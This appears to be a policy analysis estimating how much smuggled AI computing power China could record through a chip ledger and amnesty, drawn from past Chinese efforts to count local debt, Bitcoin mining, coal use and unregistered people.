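The ranges below are the author's judgment, since no published estimate seems to exist. Each is the share of smuggled computing power that the ledger would contain if Beijing made the count a priority and offered its own amnesty.

| Time after the order | Without a US promise | With a US promise that owners believe |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 40–65% | 55–75% |
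| 1 year | 55–75% | 70–85% |
| 2 years | 65–85% | 80–95% |

The first six months should go fairly well because they would cover the easiest chips to count. These include the roughly 180,000 H100e that importers may have declared to Chinese customs. Data centers, state-owned lenders and universities would report others simply because the government had asked. Progress would then slow as inspectors moved on to small sites, resold servers and owners who had ignored the order.

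The direct cost would probably be between $50 million and $300 million, mostly for the search. The result depends more on how the chips are distributed, which nobody outside China seems to know. The count could reach the top of these ranges if most of the chips are in a few dozen large data centers, but would be near the bottom if dealers scattered them over thousands of small rooms.

After two years, 99,000 to 231,000 of the 660,000 H100e would still be missing without an American promise, and 33,000 to 132,000 with one. Even 33,000 H100e would be about enough for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations, if someone could bring them all together.

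## What happened when China counted things it had long ignored

China has several times set out to count something its officials had left unrecorded for years. Once Beijing gave the order, the fieldwork usually took months, but the totals came out low where officials used a narrow definition or where holders had something to lose by coming forward. The four cases below concern local government debt, Bitcoin mining, coal use and people without household registration. They were chosen because they resemble the chip problem, so they do not show how often Chinese counts succeed in general.

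### Local government debt

Chinese law long barred local governments, with few exceptions, from running deficits or issuing bonds. They instead borrowed through companies they set up, known as local government financing vehicles, and spent the money on roads, housing and industrial parks. The loans stayed out of government budgets. Local officials won promotion for economic growth, so they had little reason to add up what that growth cost.

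Borrowing soared after the stimulus program of 2008 and 2009, and Beijing wanted to know the total. The National Audit Office reported in June 2011 that local governments had owed 10.7 trillion yuan at the end of 2010. RANE's *Beijing Downplays Its Debt Problem* (2011) notes that earlier that month the central bank had estimated 14.4 trillion yuan for their financing vehicles alone. The two official figures therefore differed by at least 3.7 trillion yuan. The audit also left out townships, the lowest level of government.

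Beijing ordered a fuller audit in July 2013. According to the National Audit Office's announcement, 54,400 auditors worked through August and September and checked 2,454,635 separate debts. They were instructed to see the people, the books and the physical assets behind each debt. They covered 7,170 financing vehicles, 62,215 government departments and agencies, and more than 33,000 townships. Each auditor handled about 45 debts, or roughly one per working day. If Beijing sent as many people to look for smuggled chips, it would have nearly one person for each of the 58,000 servers that Epoch AI's central estimate implies.

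The auditors found 17.9 trillion yuan of local debt at the end of June 2013. China Daily (2013) calculated that this was 67% more than at the end of 2010. The increase came from both new borrowing and the wider search. Two ANZ bank economists, quoted in Gulf Times, wrote that it was "still not clear" whether the 2010 and 2013 figures were comparable.

The 17.9 trillion total is also less reliable than it looks. It combines 10.9 trillion that governments were responsible for repaying, 2.7 trillion that they had guaranteed, and 4.3 trillion owed by borrowers they might have to rescue. According to a footnote in the announcement, the three should not simply be added together. The State Council had the results in mid-October, but the public did not see them until December 30. Caixin's *Rise in Total Gov't Debt* (2013) describes how, during the wait, suspicion grew about how bad they were.

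China then gave local governments a kind of amnesty. A revised budget law let provinces issue bonds from 2015, and over the next few years they used about 12 trillion yuan of these bonds to replace older, more expensive debts. The law also required local governments to stop borrowing through financing vehicles, but many continued, and China soon had a new stock of hidden debt, which Fortune (2024) defines as borrowing that a government is liable for but has not disclosed. An amnesty for smuggled chips could likewise leave a new hidden stock of chips if the trade continued after the deadline.

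In 2018 Beijing had local governments report their hidden debts to a Ministry of Finance database. The ministry held this detailed record for about six years before Beijing announced a national total in November 2024. This is some evidence that a record with many contributors does not always leak, though no foreign prosecutor was looking for this one.

### The 2024 debt swap

Changhao, in *Finance Minister's Explanation of China's Local Debt Swap Plan*, translates the statement in which the finance minister, Lan Fo'an, disclosed the total to lawmakers. Hidden debt stood at 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023. Lan planned to deal with most of it by 2028:

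*14.3 − 6 (new bonds) − 4 (existing bond quotas) − 2 (housing debt due from 2029) = 2.3 trillion yuan*

Local governments would have to pay off the remaining 2.3 trillion yuan themselves. Lan estimated that replacing 6 trillion of hidden debt with cheaper official bonds would save them about 400 billion yuan in interest.

The ministry divided the 6 trillion among localities using one national ratio, in proportion to their recorded hidden debt. A province that had reported 1 trillion yuan would get about 420 billion in bonds, but only about 210 billion if it had concealed half the debt. The swap thus rewarded places that had reported fully, although most had filed their figures years before anyone offered them anything. Lan also promised a ledger for every debt and punishment for officials who borrowed secretly again or pretended to have cleared old debts.

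The reward was smaller than the headline figure suggested. Lan spread the 4 trillion yuan over five years, at 800 billion a year, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) argues that it had to come out of bonds that local governments would otherwise have used for current spending and new projects.

A chip amnesty could use a similar formula. If Beijing gave companies permits for new foreign chips in proportion to the old ones they declared, a company that hid a server would get fewer permits, even if no inspector ever came. The formula would also tempt companies to declare chips they did not have, so officials would need to check serial numbers before issuing the permits.

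### Why outside estimates of the debt were four times higher

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put the figure at about 60 trillion yuan, according to The Edge Singapore, against the official 14.3 trillion. Much of the difference arises because the Finance Ministry counted debts that local governments had accepted as their own responsibility, while the IMF counted the borrowing of financing vehicles much more broadly because it thought the state would probably have to rescue them.

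Later official figures fill part of the gap. Caixin's *As China's Hidden Local Debts Shrink, a New Challenge Emerges* (2026) reports that hidden debt had fallen to 10.5 trillion yuan by the end of 2024. The central bank governor said that financing vehicles owed financial institutions another 14.8 trillion at that date in "operational" debt, which the campaign against hidden debt did not cover. Together they total 25.3 trillion, still less than half of the IMF's figure.

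Relabeling can make a debt problem look smaller than it is. The official list of financing vehicles shrank by 71% between March 2023 and September 2025, but a company that leaves the list may still have its debts.

A chip count would also depend on definitions, such as whether it included workstation cards linked together for training. China could correctly count every item on its own list and still declare far fewer chips than the US government believed it had.

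### The ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run computers that guess at the solution to a numerical puzzle, and the first miner to solve it in each round earns new coins. Analysts measure the miners' computing power, or hashrate, in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a billion billion guesses. In April 2021 China had about 46% of the world's hashrate. Local governments had courted the industry with tax breaks and cheap electricity, and some of the sites operated under the name of data centers.

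Beijing turned against mining that May, citing financial risk and later energy use. Provinces shut down large sites over the summer. In September eleven central agencies banned new projects and ordered existing ones to close. According to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021), Beijing would count enforcement of the ban on new projects when it assessed how well local governments were saving energy. That gave officials a reason both to find miners and to report that none were left.

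To find smaller mining operations, the state grid company looked for homes and businesses with abnormal electricity use. Telecom companies looked for customers whose machines were connecting to mining pools, online services where miners combine their work and share the rewards. One miner told The Block for *China's escalated crypto mining crackdown* (2021) that police already knew the internet addresses of the big pools, so tracing the customers was not difficult. Some people who mined at home got a phone call from their internet provider and then a visit.

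By early October 2021, the province of Jiangsu had already identified about 4,500 internet addresses that it linked to mining, and about a fifth of them belonged to public institutions, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021). In neighboring Zhejiang, investigators screened nearly 4,700 addresses and suspected that 184 were used for mining at public expense, according to The Block's *China's Zhejiang busts GPU miners earning crypto in government agencies* (2021).

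The Jiangsu miners used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, or 0.01% of the province's electricity demand. That is about 2.4 kilowatts per address, a quarter of what one server with eight AI chips draws. Chinese investigators have therefore already found large amounts of hardware on the scale of a single server within weeks. They probably found it mainly through its internet connections, since a load that small would hardly stand out on an office building's meter.

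Inner Mongolia also asked residents to report cryptocurrency miners, according to Tang's *China's cryptocurrency crackdown*. Bloomberg's *China Warns State Firms on Crypto Mining, Mulls Punitive Steps* (2021) reports that the Communist Party expelled a former official in Jiangxi province for supporting mining companies and taking bribes.

In 2022 Shanghai's economy and informatization commission told data center operators to check their own sites and their customers for cryptocurrency mining, stop any they found, and sign a pledge by June 25 that they took no part in it. Operators who broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record. The order resembled a demand for declarations, but the only acceptable declaration was that there was no mining. Operators who found miners therefore had reason to remove them or keep quiet, but not to report them to the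 city.

Some miners adapted by running their machines for only part of the week. Others made deals with factories that already used so much power that a few more machines would go unnoticed. Many used virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a computer appear to be somewhere else.

### How China's share fell to zero and came back

The best-known figures on the effect of China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining come from Cambridge University's Centre for Alternative Finance. China's share of global mining had been declining sharply even before the June crackdown, according to Rauchs, who led the center's work on digital assets. It fell to practically zero in July and August 2021, but was back at 22.3% in September, or 30.5 exahashes per second (EH/s), and was 21.1% in January 2022.

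The fall and the recovery were both probably less sudden than that. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance gets its data from a few mining pools, which report where their customers' internet connections appear to be. In *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the center doubts that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites in one month. It thinks it more likely that many never stopped, but hid behind foreign connections during the first shock of the ban and switched to Chinese ones as they grew more confident. Chinese connections were faster, and delays cost miners money.

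The same data gave Germany 3.1% and Ireland 2% of the world's mining, although the center knew of no significant mining in either country. So the zero was almost certainly false. The figure of about a fifth is also uncertain, and could be too low, because some Chinese miners may still have been using foreign connections in January 2022.

Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor, has published more recent estimates. According to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), it combines pool data with sales of mining machines and the use of particular control software, so its numbers are not directly comparable with Cambridge's. It put China at 14.1%, or about 145 EH/s, in the last quarter of 2025. A Reuters report carried by LexisNexis, *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*, attributed the comeback to cheap electricity and a data center boom in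 some energy-rich provinces. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) says most of the industry already accepted that mining had never entirely left China.

The latest figure is 12.2%, or about 115 EH/s, for the third quarter of 2026. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, links the decline over the past year to enforcement in Xinjiang, in the far west. Low Bitcoin prices must also have contributed, since miners were switching off old machines in most countries. Luxor sells equipment and services to miners and knows the business well, but it cannot inspect hidden sites in Xinjiang.

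If these machines use about 20 joules per trillion guesses, a plausible average for current equipment, 115 EH/s would draw around 2,300 megawatts, more than three times what all the smuggled AI chips would need at Epoch AI's central estimate. China apparently still has that much illegal computing hardware running five years after a national ban, even though the state-owned grid and telecom companies help enforce the ban. Some of the hardware surely survives because local officials tolerate it, and a chip count would also depend on local officials.

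### Coal that small factories burned

China's National Bureau of Statistics collected energy data directly from large companies and relied more on estimates for small ones. In the late 1990s Beijing had ordered the closure of tens of thousands of small coal mines. Many kept working, and their coal was still burned but no longer appeared in the statistics. Local governments with energy-saving targets had no reason to look for the unreported coal.

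In *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories* (2012), Guan and colleagues calculated China's 2010 emissions twice, once from national energy statistics and once by adding up the provinces' own. The provincial total was 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide higher, about as much as Japan emits in a year. Beijing had published both sets of statistics. Beijing could run the same test on chips by asking each province for a total and comparing the sum with the national count.

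The correction came from China's economic census, a routine survey held every five years in which census takers visit businesses of all sizes. The third census, carried out in early 2014 with data for the end of 2013, exposed large gaps in the data on small companies and factories. Census rules forbid any agency to punish a company for its answers, so a factory owner risked less by telling the truth to a census taker than to an ordinary inspector.

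The bureau then recalculated its figures back to 2000, and the revised series came out in 2015. Its estimate of coal use in 2012 rose 17%, from about 3.5 billion tonnes to 4.1 billion. The added 600 million tonnes equaled more than 70% of what the United States burned in a year.

The revision was smaller when measured in energy, up to 14%, because a tonne of poor coal holds less energy than a tonne of good coal. Its effect on emissions was even less clear. In *Reduced carbon emission estimates from fossil fuel combustion and cement production in China* (2015), Liu and colleagues found that China had used about 10% more energy than it reported, but also that its coal released much less carbon per tonne than international guidelines assumed. A count of chips could similarly get the number of processors right but their computing power wrong.

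The coal revision is the only one of the four cases that affected an international commitment. China had promised to cut its emissions per unit of economic output by a set percentage from the 2005 level, and the revision changed the 2005 figure as well as the recent ones. The revision became widely known weeks before the Paris climate conference of December 2015. Other governments do not seem to have accused Beijing of cheating. China had corrected its own numbers, though quietly, and the correction made it look worse.

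The next census, for 2018, raised the estimate of that year's total energy use by less than 2%. This suggests that the 2013 census had corrected most of the undercount, though both censuses relied on what businesses reported.

### Thirteen million people without papers

Every Chinese citizen is supposed to have a household registration, or hukou, which people need for public schooling, health insurance, marriage and an identity card. The 2010 census found about 13 million people without one, roughly 1% of the population. Most were children born in violation of the one-child policy. Their parents owed a "social maintenance fee" that could exceed several years' income, and many local police stations would not register a child until the family had paid. Others had lost their papers, had no birth certificate, or lived with families that had never formally adopted them.

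Of the four cases, unregistered births are the clearest example of deliberate blindness, because local officials often knew about them. In *Delayed Registration and Identifying the "Missing Girls" in China* (2016), Shi and Kennedy describe how village officials and families tacitly cooperated to keep births unregistered. These officials had to enforce Beijing's orders on people they lived among, and one who reported every extra child would have missed the birth targets and angered the neighbors.

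Shi and Kennedy also found that some of the missing children were counted later. The 2010 census had about 4 million more 20-year-olds than the number of children recorded as born in 1990, and the additional people included about a million more women than men. Many families had evidently registered their daughters years late, when the girls needed papers for school, work or marriage.

The government ended the one-child policy on January 1, 2016, which removed much of the reason for refusing registration. Two weeks later it published an order to register everyone who lacked a hukou. The order banned local officials from setting any conditions, including payment of the fee. People still had to show who they were, and some children born outside a hospital needed a DNA test to do so.

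Registration did not fully protect parents from penalties. The police could no longer demand the fee, but family planning offices could still pursue parents for earlier violations, and the government did not abolish the fee until 2021. A parent who registered a child therefore had to trust that another office would not use the new record. Chinese companies with smuggled chips would have the same worry about Washington, which Beijing could not restrain as it could its own family planning offices.

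The Ministry of Public Security has since reported registering more than 10 million people. The number who remain unregistered is uncertain, partly because the 13 million figure was a census estimate of people whose families had often avoided officials.

### How the four compare with AI chips

| | Size and mobility | Reasons to hide | Amnesty or punishment | Speed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
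| **Local debt** | 17.9 trillion yuan in 2013; stays with a known borrower and lender | Borrowing limits; officials' careers | Cheaper bonds for recorded debt; penalties for new hidden debt | Two months of fieldwork; published after five | Official total in 2023 was about a quarter of the IMF's |
| **Bitcoin mining** | About 30 EH/s in September 2021; machines are easy to move | Owners would lose their business | Punishment only | Provinces found thousands of addresses within weeks | About 115 EH/s in 2026 |
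| **Coal** | 600 million unrecorded tonnes in 2012; bulky, and gone once burned | Closure orders; energy targets | Census answers could not lead to penalties | A year or more after the fieldwork | Next census added less than 2% to total energy use |
| **Unregistered people** | 13 million; mobile, but in need of papers | Heavy fees for extra births | Registration without conditions; fees still possible | Several years | Unknown |

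Bitcoin mining is the case most like the chip trade. Both involve valuable machines that private owners bought for profit and can resell or move by truck. Both use a lot of electricity, and some of the hardware from each turned up in public institutions.

Some differences between AI chips and Bitcoin mining machines make the chips harder to find, and others make them easier to find. A miner has to keep in touch with a pool or the wider Bitcoin network, and investigators can watch for that traffic, while a company can train an AI model inside one building without contacting any service that the police know about. Outsiders can also calculate the Bitcoin network's total hashrate at any moment, so they know how much computing power they are trying to locate, but there is no similar public signal for the world's AI chips.

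On the other hand, a mining machine can earn money in a shed beside a remote dam, while AI servers are worth much more with fast connections, skilled staff and paying customers, which tend to keep them in data centers. Beijing also wanted the miners gone, so anyone who came forward lost the business, but it would presumably want to keep its AI chips running and could honestly tell owners so.

The debt audit is the better model for how to carry out a count. A loan has both a lender and a borrower, so the auditors could compare two sets of books. Some smuggled chips can be checked in a similar way, against the records of a leasing company, a landlord or a customer. But many more probably passed from a dealer to a buyer, neither of whom wants a record.

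Unregistered people had a strong reason to be counted, since a child without papers could not easily go to school. Server owners have less reason to register their machines, which work just as well without papers. Beijing could give them more reason by requiring registration for something they need, such as a large electricity connection, insurance or a bank loan. The central bank's loan registry already has this effect on a small scale.
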